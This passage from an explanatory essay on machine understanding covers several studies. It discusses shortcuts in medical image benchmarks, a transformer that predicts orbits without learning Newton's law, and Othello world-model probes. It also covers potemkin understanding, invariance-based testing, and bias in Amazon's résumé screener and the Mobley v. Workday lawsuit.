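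One way to tell these cases apart is to keep the text and change the picture. A team that included the cardiologist Eric Topol did this in a series of stress tests. Topol (2026) announced in June that *Nature Medicine* had published the study, and said of the models, "They're not ready." The figures that follow are from the study's first version, which dates from 2025. The published figures may differ, because Topol lists Claude 3.5 among the models and the first version did not include it.

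The researchers took questions from the Image Challenge, a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and replaced each image with one that supported a different option, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. The drop is a real failure, because a doctor who gave the old answer to a new image would be making a serious mistake.

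Even so, GPT-5 must have been using the images. A model that ignored them would have kept its old answers, 83% of which matched the old image, so at most 17% could have matched the new one. GPT-5's answers matched the new image 52% of the time.

Another test supports the same conclusion. The researchers selected quiz questions that require the image, then either shuffled the answer options or replaced wrong options with other plausible ones. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%.

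| Options | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Shuffled | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Shuffling the answer options should make no difference to a model that knows the answer. The drop in the text-only column suggests that GPT-5 had partly relied on the position of the right option, although another model, o4-mini, showed no such drop. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to chance, so the clue it had been using was in those options. Its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%. The new wrong options were probably easier to rule out from the image, which again means that the model was using the image.

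How much a score depends on images also varies between benchmarks. Without images, GPT-5 lost 13.3 percentage points on a filtered set of 743 Image Challenge questions but only 3.7 on a filtered set of 1,141 questions from the Clinical Challenge, a quiz from the medical journal *JAMA*. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be solved from the text. This makes the quiz a poor test of whether a model can read a scan, although models are not wrong to use a patient's history, which is legitimate evidence that doctors use too.

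Scoring models by accuracy can also penalise them for responding correctly to a missing image. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the text-only version of the questions that require an image, because it often declined to choose an option. A clinic would want a model to decline in this situation, but a developer who compared models by this score alone would prefer one that guessed.

### Correct answers with invented explanations

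In the same stress tests, the researchers read samples of the reasoning that models wrote before answering and found correct answers based on features the image did not contain. So a doctor may not be able to rely on this reasoning to check whether a model looked at the scan. When a model misread an image at the start, its later reasoning often reinforced the mistake. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD and the Image Challenge for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 percentage points.

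A model's explanation can contradict its answer. In Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a model trained only on text received a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan and was asked whether the liver was normal. It produced reasoning that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, followed by a confident answer that the liver was normal. A model trained on both images and text identified the mismatch and would not give a confident answer.

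However, training with images did not always make models depend on them more. In the same work, the most accurate model was trained with images and reached 58.8% accuracy across four benchmarks. It also scored lowest on a measure of how sensitive its answers were to the image, so choosing a model by accuracy would have meant choosing the one that depended least on images.

Good medical knowledge in text can hide weak reading of images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on low back pain. The models got 88.4% of the text tasks right but did poorly at diagnosing from images alone. The image part was a small exploratory test, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is in general.

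A model's explanation can mention a feature that its answer did not depend on. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied medical images marked with an arrow, circle or other drawn hint to the answer. They edited the marks out of 200 images and asked the models the same questions again. Some models that had often mentioned the marks in their explanations lost little accuracy without them. Others lost more, including GPT-5.4-mini, whose accuracy fell by 3.55 percentage points. Reading the explanations would not have shown which models would lose more accuracy.

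### How the wording gives away the answer

Wang and colleagues also looked for the clues that make questions answerable without images. They examined 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks and tested newer models than the Stanford study did, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. In one experiment they gave 13 configurations of openly available models different parts of each question. On average, the models got these shares right:

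| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Removing the image lowered scores by less than 9 percentage points, while removing the question lowered them by almost 19. The image still helped, because models did much better with the image and options than with the options alone.

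The answer options alone can hint at the correct answer. The researchers trained a program to guess from the options, simple statistics about them and the name of the dataset. It got 57.8% right on the MedThinkVQA benchmark, where chance is 20%, and 51.7% on the *JAMA* quiz, where chance is about 25%.

One clue is that the right option is often the longest, because the question writer took care to make it precise. Wang and colleagues collected 306 questions with this flaw and had GPT-5.4 edit the options slightly to remove the difference in length, keeping the medical content and the right answer. Seventeen model configurations answered the original and edited versions 20 times each, and their accuracy was on average 6.6 percentage points lower on the edited questions.

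Two other clues had smaller effects. Wrong options sometimes contain words such as "always" or "never", which make them easy to dismiss, and removing this clue lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. In other questions only the right option specified a place, direction or similar detail, and removing that difference lowered accuracy by 4.8 points.

An edit can make a question harder in ways unrelated to the clue, so the researchers checked which wrong answers the models switched to. When the clue was an option's length, models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 percentage points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often. A general increase in difficulty would not produce that pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the edits could have made those options more medically convincing as well as longer. Medical reviewers checked a sample of 150 edits to the options and judged 142 valid.

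### Removing the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for discarding questions that are answerable without images before comparing a particular group of models. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The testers then remove every question that at least one model got right, and compare the models with images on the remaining questions.

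The researchers applied B-Clean to three benchmarks using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It removed about three quarters of the questions from each. On MedXpertQA-MM, 514 of 2,000 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that text clues had partly inflated the original rankings. But in both cases, the models that swapped places scored within about 2 percentage points of each other on the few hundred remaining questions, so the change could easily be due to chance.

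B-Clean also removes good questions. Suppose a benchmark has five options per question and no clues in its text, and three models guess independently at random. Each model has a one-in-five chance of being right, so at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would discard those questions even though nothing is wrong with them.

Cleaning also leaves a disproportionate share of questions whose text points to the wrong answer, because models that lack the image tend to get these wrong, and questions they get wrong are kept. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with images on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. A low score on the cleaned benchmark doesn't measure how well a model reads images, and the researchers say the results are only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

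Wang and colleagues started with 4,432 questions from three benchmarks, removed or edited those with known clues, and selected for difficulty and dependence on the image. The resulting set of 1,000 questions is also called MedQA-MM. Models that received only the text got 5.2% right, far below chance, which suggests that the selection favoured questions whose text misleads models. They got 26.6% right when given the image, question and options, and 28.5% when given only the image and options.

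It is odd that the question makes results slightly worse. Misleading text in the question would explain this. A language model judged that the question's text had contributed to 32 of 300 wrong answers, and medical experts agreed with the model in 92% of the 100 cases they reviewed.

In a separate sample of 70 errors, 36 came from misreading the image or reasoning badly about it. Another 29 came from problems with the questions or the data, so some of the models' wrong answers may be due to flaws in the benchmark even after this filtering.

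## A model that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity

It is hard to tell whether a medical model has learned the full rule that connects a scan to a diagnosis, because nobody can write that rule down. Planetary orbits are a simpler case because they follow a short, known law, and a computer can simulate as many of them as a researcher wants. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated orbits to test whether a network that predicts well has also learned the underlying rule.

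In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This gave accurate predictions but did not explain why the orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravitation, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them.

Suppose a planet moves around a star in a circular orbit, and two programs predict where it will go next. The first fits a curve to the planet's past positions and extends it. The second calculates the star's pull and how that pull changes the planet's velocity. The programs agree on every ordinary orbit, so testing them on more ordinary orbits cannot distinguish them. If the star suddenly loses half its mass, the first program still predicts a circle, while the second correctly predicts that the planet will leave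 for good, because the planet's speed is now exactly enough to escape.

### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of positions from solar systems with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a token, one of the symbols a language model reads and writes. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position.

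The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in the true values. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement.

The researchers next retrained the network on a few examples to output forces instead of positions. A few examples fit many rules, so a learner's answers to the remaining cases show its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some rules over others. A network that had organised its knowledge around masses and distances should have learned forces easily, because force is a simple function of both.

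The model did not learn the law of gravity. The researchers first gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then retrained it on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated two-body systems and tested it on another 1,000. A light planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its orbit, so they also gave the model the true force at two points in each test system. The model then only had to work out how the force changes with distance.

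To express the network's answers as a law, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of mathematical operations for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions.

| Sample | Recovered formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
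| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information and the formula search worked.

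Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same retrained network, and a formula search returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple pattern. A safer conclusion is that no simple law describes the forces the network predicts. In either case, the network had learned to predict positions almost perfectly without learning Newton's law.

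They also tried three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could almost certainly have reproduced Newton's law, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so they had to infer that the law applied. The test was small, and the models date from 2025.

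### Could a different design find the law?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the tokens. Neighbouring bins start out as unrelated symbols, so the network must learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the tokens' internal representations reproduced the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate coordinates, a network can hardly calculate distances or the gravitational force, which depends on the square of the distance.

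Liu and colleagues gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Two are enough to apply Newton's law, because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

To find out what each network had learned, small separate models called probes were trained to read quantities from its internal values. The table shows the R² of those readings.

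| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions represented the orbit much as Kepler did, while the one given two represented the force. The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the one that represented the force less well.

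This shows that transformers can represent gravitational force after training only on orbits. However, the task was easier than the original one because the star's gravity had the same strength in every simulation. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to infer a mass. Limiting the network to two positions also builds in existing knowledge of physics. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right law would work in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this by retraining it for a new task.

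### Networks that keep track of an Othello board

The best-known evidence that networks build internal models of a task comes from Othello, a game played on an 8-by-8 board. On each move, a player places a disc and flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another of their own discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board.

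In new games, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal values. The best probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To check whether the network used this information, they changed the internal values until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes. This is strong evidence that the network used its representation of the board to predict moves.

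Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which could only add up weighted internal values, were wrong more than 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that these probes tested for black and white discs, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A simple probe works when it tests for those categories instead. Someone who tests a network only for the concepts that people use may miss what it has learned.

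A probe can also score well because much of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how much of the board anyone could predict from which squares the players have used, and when, without working out any flips. Only accuracy beyond that level is evidence that the network follows the flips. The evidence for an internal board was strongest when probes classified discs as the player's own or the opponent's.

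Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks too, with a less favourable result. They assigned every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, retrained a network on 100 examples, and examined its answers to other move sequences. After repeating this with many sets of labels, they calculated two scores:

- Respecting state: how often the network gives the same answer to two move sequences that lead to the same board.
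- Distinguishing state: how often it gives different answers to two sequences that lead to different boards.

They rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and 0.624. It was especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves, and on those its second score fell to 0.458. This makes sense because its original training rewarded only legal moves, which didn't require telling such boards apart.

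A transformer that had never trained on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843, so these scores alone would suggest that training on the game taught the other network nothing useful. But when the researchers retrained both networks to judge which colour had more discs, the one with Othello training was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, so its knowledge of the board did partly carry over to a new question.

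Much of the apparent conflict between the Othello studies comes from two meanings of "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the term for an internal representation from which someone could reconstruct the hidden state, such as the board, and Othello networks have one. Vafa and colleagues apply a stricter test by asking whether a network relies on that state when it learns something new.

A chess network that tracks the board in ordinary games may still fail in unusual ones, so a low error rate in ordinary games does not show that it has learned the rules for every position. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 chess networks against opponents designed to expose their errors. For most networks, at least one opponent succeeded almost every time.

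### Can text alone give a system meaning?

Some philosophers would say that an internal board, however accurate, does not amount to understanding. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to write replies that convince Chinese speakers outside. The person does not understand the conversation, and Searle argues that a computer running a program understands no more than the person does. A common reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and the whole system may understand. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, so that they were the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

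Stevan Harnad made a related argument in 1990. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the problem he described to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, in which every symbol leads only to more symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, whatever its size, because meaning connects words to something outside the text.

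The Othello network is a partial counterexample, since it reconstructed a board that never appeared in its training data. But writing about coffee doesn't determine its taste in the way that the moves and rules of Othello completely determine the board. Many current models also train on images, which may connect them to the world outside text, although the medical models in the previous section sometimes answered without using that connection.

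Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, consider a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis in an unusual case. A benchmark score of 95% doesn't settle this, because the model could have achieved it with shortcuts. They argue that if she asks whether the model tracks the causes of the disease or only superficial correlations, she is asking about understanding, even if she avoids the word.

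They also reject the assumption that a system either understands a subject or doesn't. A language model runs many mechanisms in parallel, some sound and some crude, and its answer depends on which have the most influence. They propose asking whether a sound mechanism exists, whether the model uses it reliably, and whether it controls the output. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly credits current models with substantial functional understanding in limited areas, but not with human-like experience.

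Researchers also disagree about whether language models reason. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what transformers compute, while *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) counts the step-by-step work of newer models as a form of reasoning.

Searle's argument applies equally to a network that has learned the law of gravity and one that has not, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. The view that understanding comes in degrees can help, because it predicts that the two networks will behave differently. It does not refute Searle's argument, because behaviour cannot settle the question he was asking.

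### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often ask students to define a concept, because a student who can define it can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether this holds for language models. Two of the researchers, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, had also worked on the orbit study.

Their argument starts from how people misunderstand concepts. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if only people who understand the concept can answer all of them correctly. An exam built from keystones is a valid test for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. If a model passes the keystone but still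 misunderstands the concept, they call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

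For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the researchers report average failure rates of 0.55 at classifying examples, 0.40 at producing them and 0.40 at editing them. They doubled the classification error rate so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. The post halves all three rates, although the paper's description of its table mentions scaling only for classification. Its better objection is that the study had no human comparison. Students do memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not guarantee understanding even in people. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

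Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, and this only modestly improved its performance on other examples. But the lack of a human baseline matters, because their argument depends on a difference between models and people.

They also asked each model to produce an example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the example was valid. GPT-4o's two answers were inconsistent in about 32% of cases, compared with under 2% for o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering. Conflicting mechanisms of the kind Queloz and Beckmann describe could explain why a model gives a good definition and then a bad example. If so, a model that gives a bad example may still have the concept, but its good definition is little reason to trust its next answer.

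The models in that study are now old, but newer systems show a similar gap. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examined cases in which a system read every relevant fact correctly and still chose the wrong action. Fourteen systems that answer quickly all failed in this way on the same 141 situations. GPT-6.1, which deliberates before answering, chose correctly in 88% of all situations tested but in only 40% of those 141.

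### What a new mathematical proof can show

Research mathematics provides some of the strongest evidence against the claim that language models only repeat patterns from their training text. If a model proves a theorem nobody had proved before, the finished proof cannot have been in its training data. If a computer program also verifies every step, the proof's acceptance does not depend on a persuasive explanation or a lenient judge. Clues in the wording, which can lead a model to the right answer on a multiple-choice question, cannot supply a long valid proof.

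A proof does not show how the model will perform elsewhere. The program checks only the proof, not the process that produced it, and a published success may follow many failed attempts that nobody counted. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

Mathematics also has an unusually strict check. The program rejects a proof if any step is invalid, while a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for months. A model's success in mathematics therefore shows that it can solve hard new problems, but not that it uses the right evidence when it reads a scan.

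### Changes that should and should not affect the answer

The two scores from the Othello experiment suggest a practical way to test whether a system understands its task, under the working definition of relying on the features that make an answer correct. Before testing a system, its users can list which changes should alter the right answer and which should not.

| Task | Should leave the answer alone | Should alter the answer |
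|---|---|---|
| Size of the force on a planet | Rotating the whole orbit | Doubling the distance, which cuts the force to a quarter |
| Legal moves in Othello | Reaching the same board, with the same player to move, by another sequence | Changing a disc that makes a move possible |
| Diagnosis from a chest X-ray | Changing the letter that marks left or right | Substituting a scan that shows a different disease |
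| Judging a definition | Rewording it without changing its meaning | Leaving out a necessary condition |

Both columns are necessary. A program that always answers "no disease" is unaffected by irrelevant changes, but also by relevant ones. A program that answers at random will often change its answer when it should, so the new answer must also be right.

Tests often leave out changes to a problem that should alter its answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes "trap" versions of scientific problems, in which the usual method no longer applies. The researchers worked out in advance what wrong numbers a model would produce if it used that method anyway. Among traps based on problems that a model had already solved, the failure rate ranged from 36% for weaker configurations to 3% for stronger ones.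 In the clearest case, however, seven of the nine configurations returned exactly the predicted wrong answer.

A model can also notice a relevant change and fail to act on it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions to make them false and asked models to judge them. One altered definition described a standby component that switches on after a failure, but omitted the requirement that the failure be in the primary component. Two reasoning models accepted it. In other cases, a model mentioned the problem in its written reasoning but still accepted the definition. People might also miss some of the subtler alterations, so a fair test would include human judges.

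Each original and its altered version should count as a pair, because a correct answer to one version alone does not show that the system relied on the feature that changed. A system that gets 90% of the originals and 90% of the altered versions right may get both right in only 80% of the pairs.

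## Résumé screening at Amazon and the lawsuit against Workday

A program that rates applicants for programming jobs should give an applicant the same score whether she captained a chess club or a women's chess club, because the difference has no bearing on how well she would write software. The Reuters journalist Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that Amazon had built a program that scored the two differently.

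An employer wants to find the applicants who would do the job best. Nobody can observe job performance in advance, so a screening program relies on a proxy, such as how closely a résumé resembles those of past candidates or how many of its skills match the job advertisement.

### Amazon's experiment

Amazon started the project in 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to around a dozen people. The program rated candidates from one to five stars. One person involved said everyone wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five, whom Amazon would then hire.

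The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. It trained the models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the program was not treating men and women equally for software developer and other technical jobs. It penalised résumés that contained the word "women's" and gave lower ratings to graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as knowing common programming languages, but favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

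Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but the models could still have discriminated in other ways. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017.

Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources said that Amazon shut the project down when its results were almost random. Later accounts tend to leave this out. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, for example, says Amazon had to withdraw the tool because it was methodically filtering out women's CVs. Both problems can occur together, because ratings can have almost nothing to do with ability and still be slightly lower for women on average.

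Dastin's account relies on five anonymous sources. Amazon published no models, data or scores, so outsiders do not know how large the penalties were or what test revealed them. The company said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Nobody has shown that any woman was turned down for a job because of the tool.

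The label the models were trained to predict is also unknown. Dastin attributes the bias to the large majority of men among past applicants. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data will almost certainly reproduce the existing workforce. That explanation holds if the models learned to recognise typical past candidates.

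If Amazon's models learned to predict whom the company had hired, a male majority among applicants would not be enough to make them penalise the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, and Amazon hired one in ten of each. The word would then predict nothing about hiring, so training would not lead a model to penalise it. A penalty would appear if Amazon had hired a smaller share of the women than of the men. Adding more women's résumés could correct a model that favours typical candidates, but not one that has learned to copy biased decisions.

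### Why deleting a word does not remove the pattern

If past recruiters favoured men, any information that helps predict an applicant's sex will also help a model predict the recruiters' decisions, so training will tend to make the model use it. The word "women's" is an obvious clue, but a model can also infer sex from many weaker ones.

The table shows how well someone could guess an applicant's sex by counting certain ordinary words, if each word appeared on 40% of men's résumés and 20% of women's. The calculation assumes that the words appear independently of one another and that the pool has equal numbers of men and women.

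| Number of words in the set | Guess "man" if the résumé contains | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | that word | 60% |
| 10 | at least 3 of them | 76% |
| 50 | at least 15 of them | 94% |

Real words tend to occur together, so each additional word would help less than it does here. But Amazon's models had about 50,000 terms to draw on, and a person reading them would find nothing suspicious about a verb such as "executed".

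Deleting "women's" still helps a woman whose résumé contains no other clue to her sex. But if the developers retrain the model without the word, it may give more weight to the remaining clues, because they now supply information the word used to provide. Leaving race out of the inputs failed to fix the hospital algorithm for a similar reason.

Removing every term that men and women use at different rates would remove some that describe skills the job requires. A better approach is to compare the ratings of men and women with similar qualifications. To do this, the employer needs to know applicants' sex and have a measure of their qualifications that does not depend on its own past decisions.

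### The applicants nobody hired

A model that copies biased decisions will do well when its developers test it against more of the same decisions. Job performance would be a better label, but an employer can record it only for the people it hires. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 300 of the applicants would do well. A screening program chooses 100 of them, and the employer hires everyone it chose.

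| | Would do well | Would do badly | Does the employer learn which? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 70 | 30 | Yes |
| Rejected | 230 | 670 | No |

The employer finds that 70 of its 100 new employees do well. With only 100 jobs, it had to turn away many capable people, but it also hired 30 people who did badly while rejecting 230 who would have done well. Its records do not show those 230 rejections as errors. If only 10 of the rejected applicants would have done well, the program would have found 70 of the 80 good candidates, and the employer's records would be the same.

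An employer cannot easily count the good applicants its screening software wrongly rejects, because they go to work somewhere else, whereas a hospital can count the sepsis cases an alarm misses, because the patients are still there and most of their diagnoses eventually enter the records.

Selective labels can also make a mistake permanent. Suppose 70% of a firm's recruits do well, whether or not they have a gap in their employment history. The firm has hired 500 people without a gap, of whom 350 did well, and five people with a gap, of whom two did well. A result at least that poor would happen by chance about 16% of the time. A program trained on these records estimates a 40% chance of success for people with gaps and 70% for everyone else, so it stops recommending people with gaps. The firm then hires no more of them and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

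### Interviewing uncertain candidates on purpose

In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman propose an algorithm that sometimes selects candidates in order to learn about them. They treat hiring as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which a gambler must choose between the machine with the best record so far and machines she has hardly tried, which may be better.

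Their algorithm adds a bonus to each candidate's estimated chance of success, with a larger bonus for more uncertain estimates. In the example above, suppose the bonus is two standard errors, a common measure of uncertainty. The estimate for people without gaps rises only from 70% to 74%, because it is based on 500 cases. The estimate for people with gaps is based on only five, so it rises from 40% to 84%, and the algorithm selects some of them next. If they do well, their estimate rises, correcting the original mistake, but if they do badly, the bonus shrinks and the algorithm stops choosing them.

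Li, Raymond and Bergman tested the idea on past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared their exploring algorithm with the company's recruiters and with a conventional algorithm that always selected the candidates with the highest estimates. Both algorithms chose interviewees who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' picks. The conventional algorithm selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the exploring algorithm selected a more diverse group than the recruiters.

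The researchers faced the selective labels problem themselves, because nobody knew how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done in an interview. One of their solutions relied on some of the company's screeners being more lenient than others. Borderline applicants who got an interview only because a lenient screener read their résumé give some idea of how similar applicants who didn't get one would have done.

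The study used one company's past records, and the algorithm did not choose real interviewees. It measured quality mainly by whether the company hired the person, which is another proxy. If the interviewers were biased, an algorithm could raise this measure by learning whom they liked. Still, the results are good evidence against the assumption that a firm must accept less diversity to get better predictions. Interviews also let a company learn something about an unfamiliar kind of candidate at fairly low cost, without hiring anyone.

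### Mobley's claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) cites the company's figure of more than 11,500 organisations using its software. Some use it only for other purposes, such as payroll. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that not all employers who hire through Workday use its AI tools.

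The lawsuit against Workday concerns three of its tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills from a job advertisement and from an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch searches for past applicants who might suit a new job. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports Workday's statement that most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match.

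Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and received no offers, although he met the requirements. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

Mobley's résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. A person or a program could use this line to guess his race, sex and approximate age, just as Amazon's models could use the name of a women's college. That makes his claim plausible but does not show that Workday's software made this guess.

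No court has found that the software discriminated against Mobley or anyone else. The rulings so far cover only which claims can continue and who may join them.

### What the court has decided

Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed Mobley's first complaint but allowed him to amend it. In July 2024, she let the main claims in the amended complaint go ahead (Lin, 2024, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). They rely on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She also ruled that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers, because Mobley alleged that they had delegated part of their hiring to its tools. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so her decision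 is not evidence about how the software works.

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The group covers people who have applied through Workday since September 2020, had their applications "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by its AI, and received no recommendation. The court required only a plausible case that these people were in a similar position and left closer examination of the evidence for later.

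Workday argued that nobody belonged to this group because its software does not recommend applicants. The court replied that a "low" skills match could count as being denied a recommendation. But it excluded people whom the software had screened only by the employer's own criteria, since Workday would then be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. The court did not accept that number as a reason to withhold the notice. More than 15,000 people have since joined the lawsuit.

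In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not job applicants, as HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let the company appeal that decision immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### The ruling on "proxy indicators"

Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges discrimination against people with physical disabilities. Her complaint says hiring software can identify "proxy indicators" of poor health, such as employment gaps, medical leave or signs of treatment and recovery. In this lawsuit, a proxy is a cue that reveals a protected trait, rather than a measure that stands in for the employer's goal.

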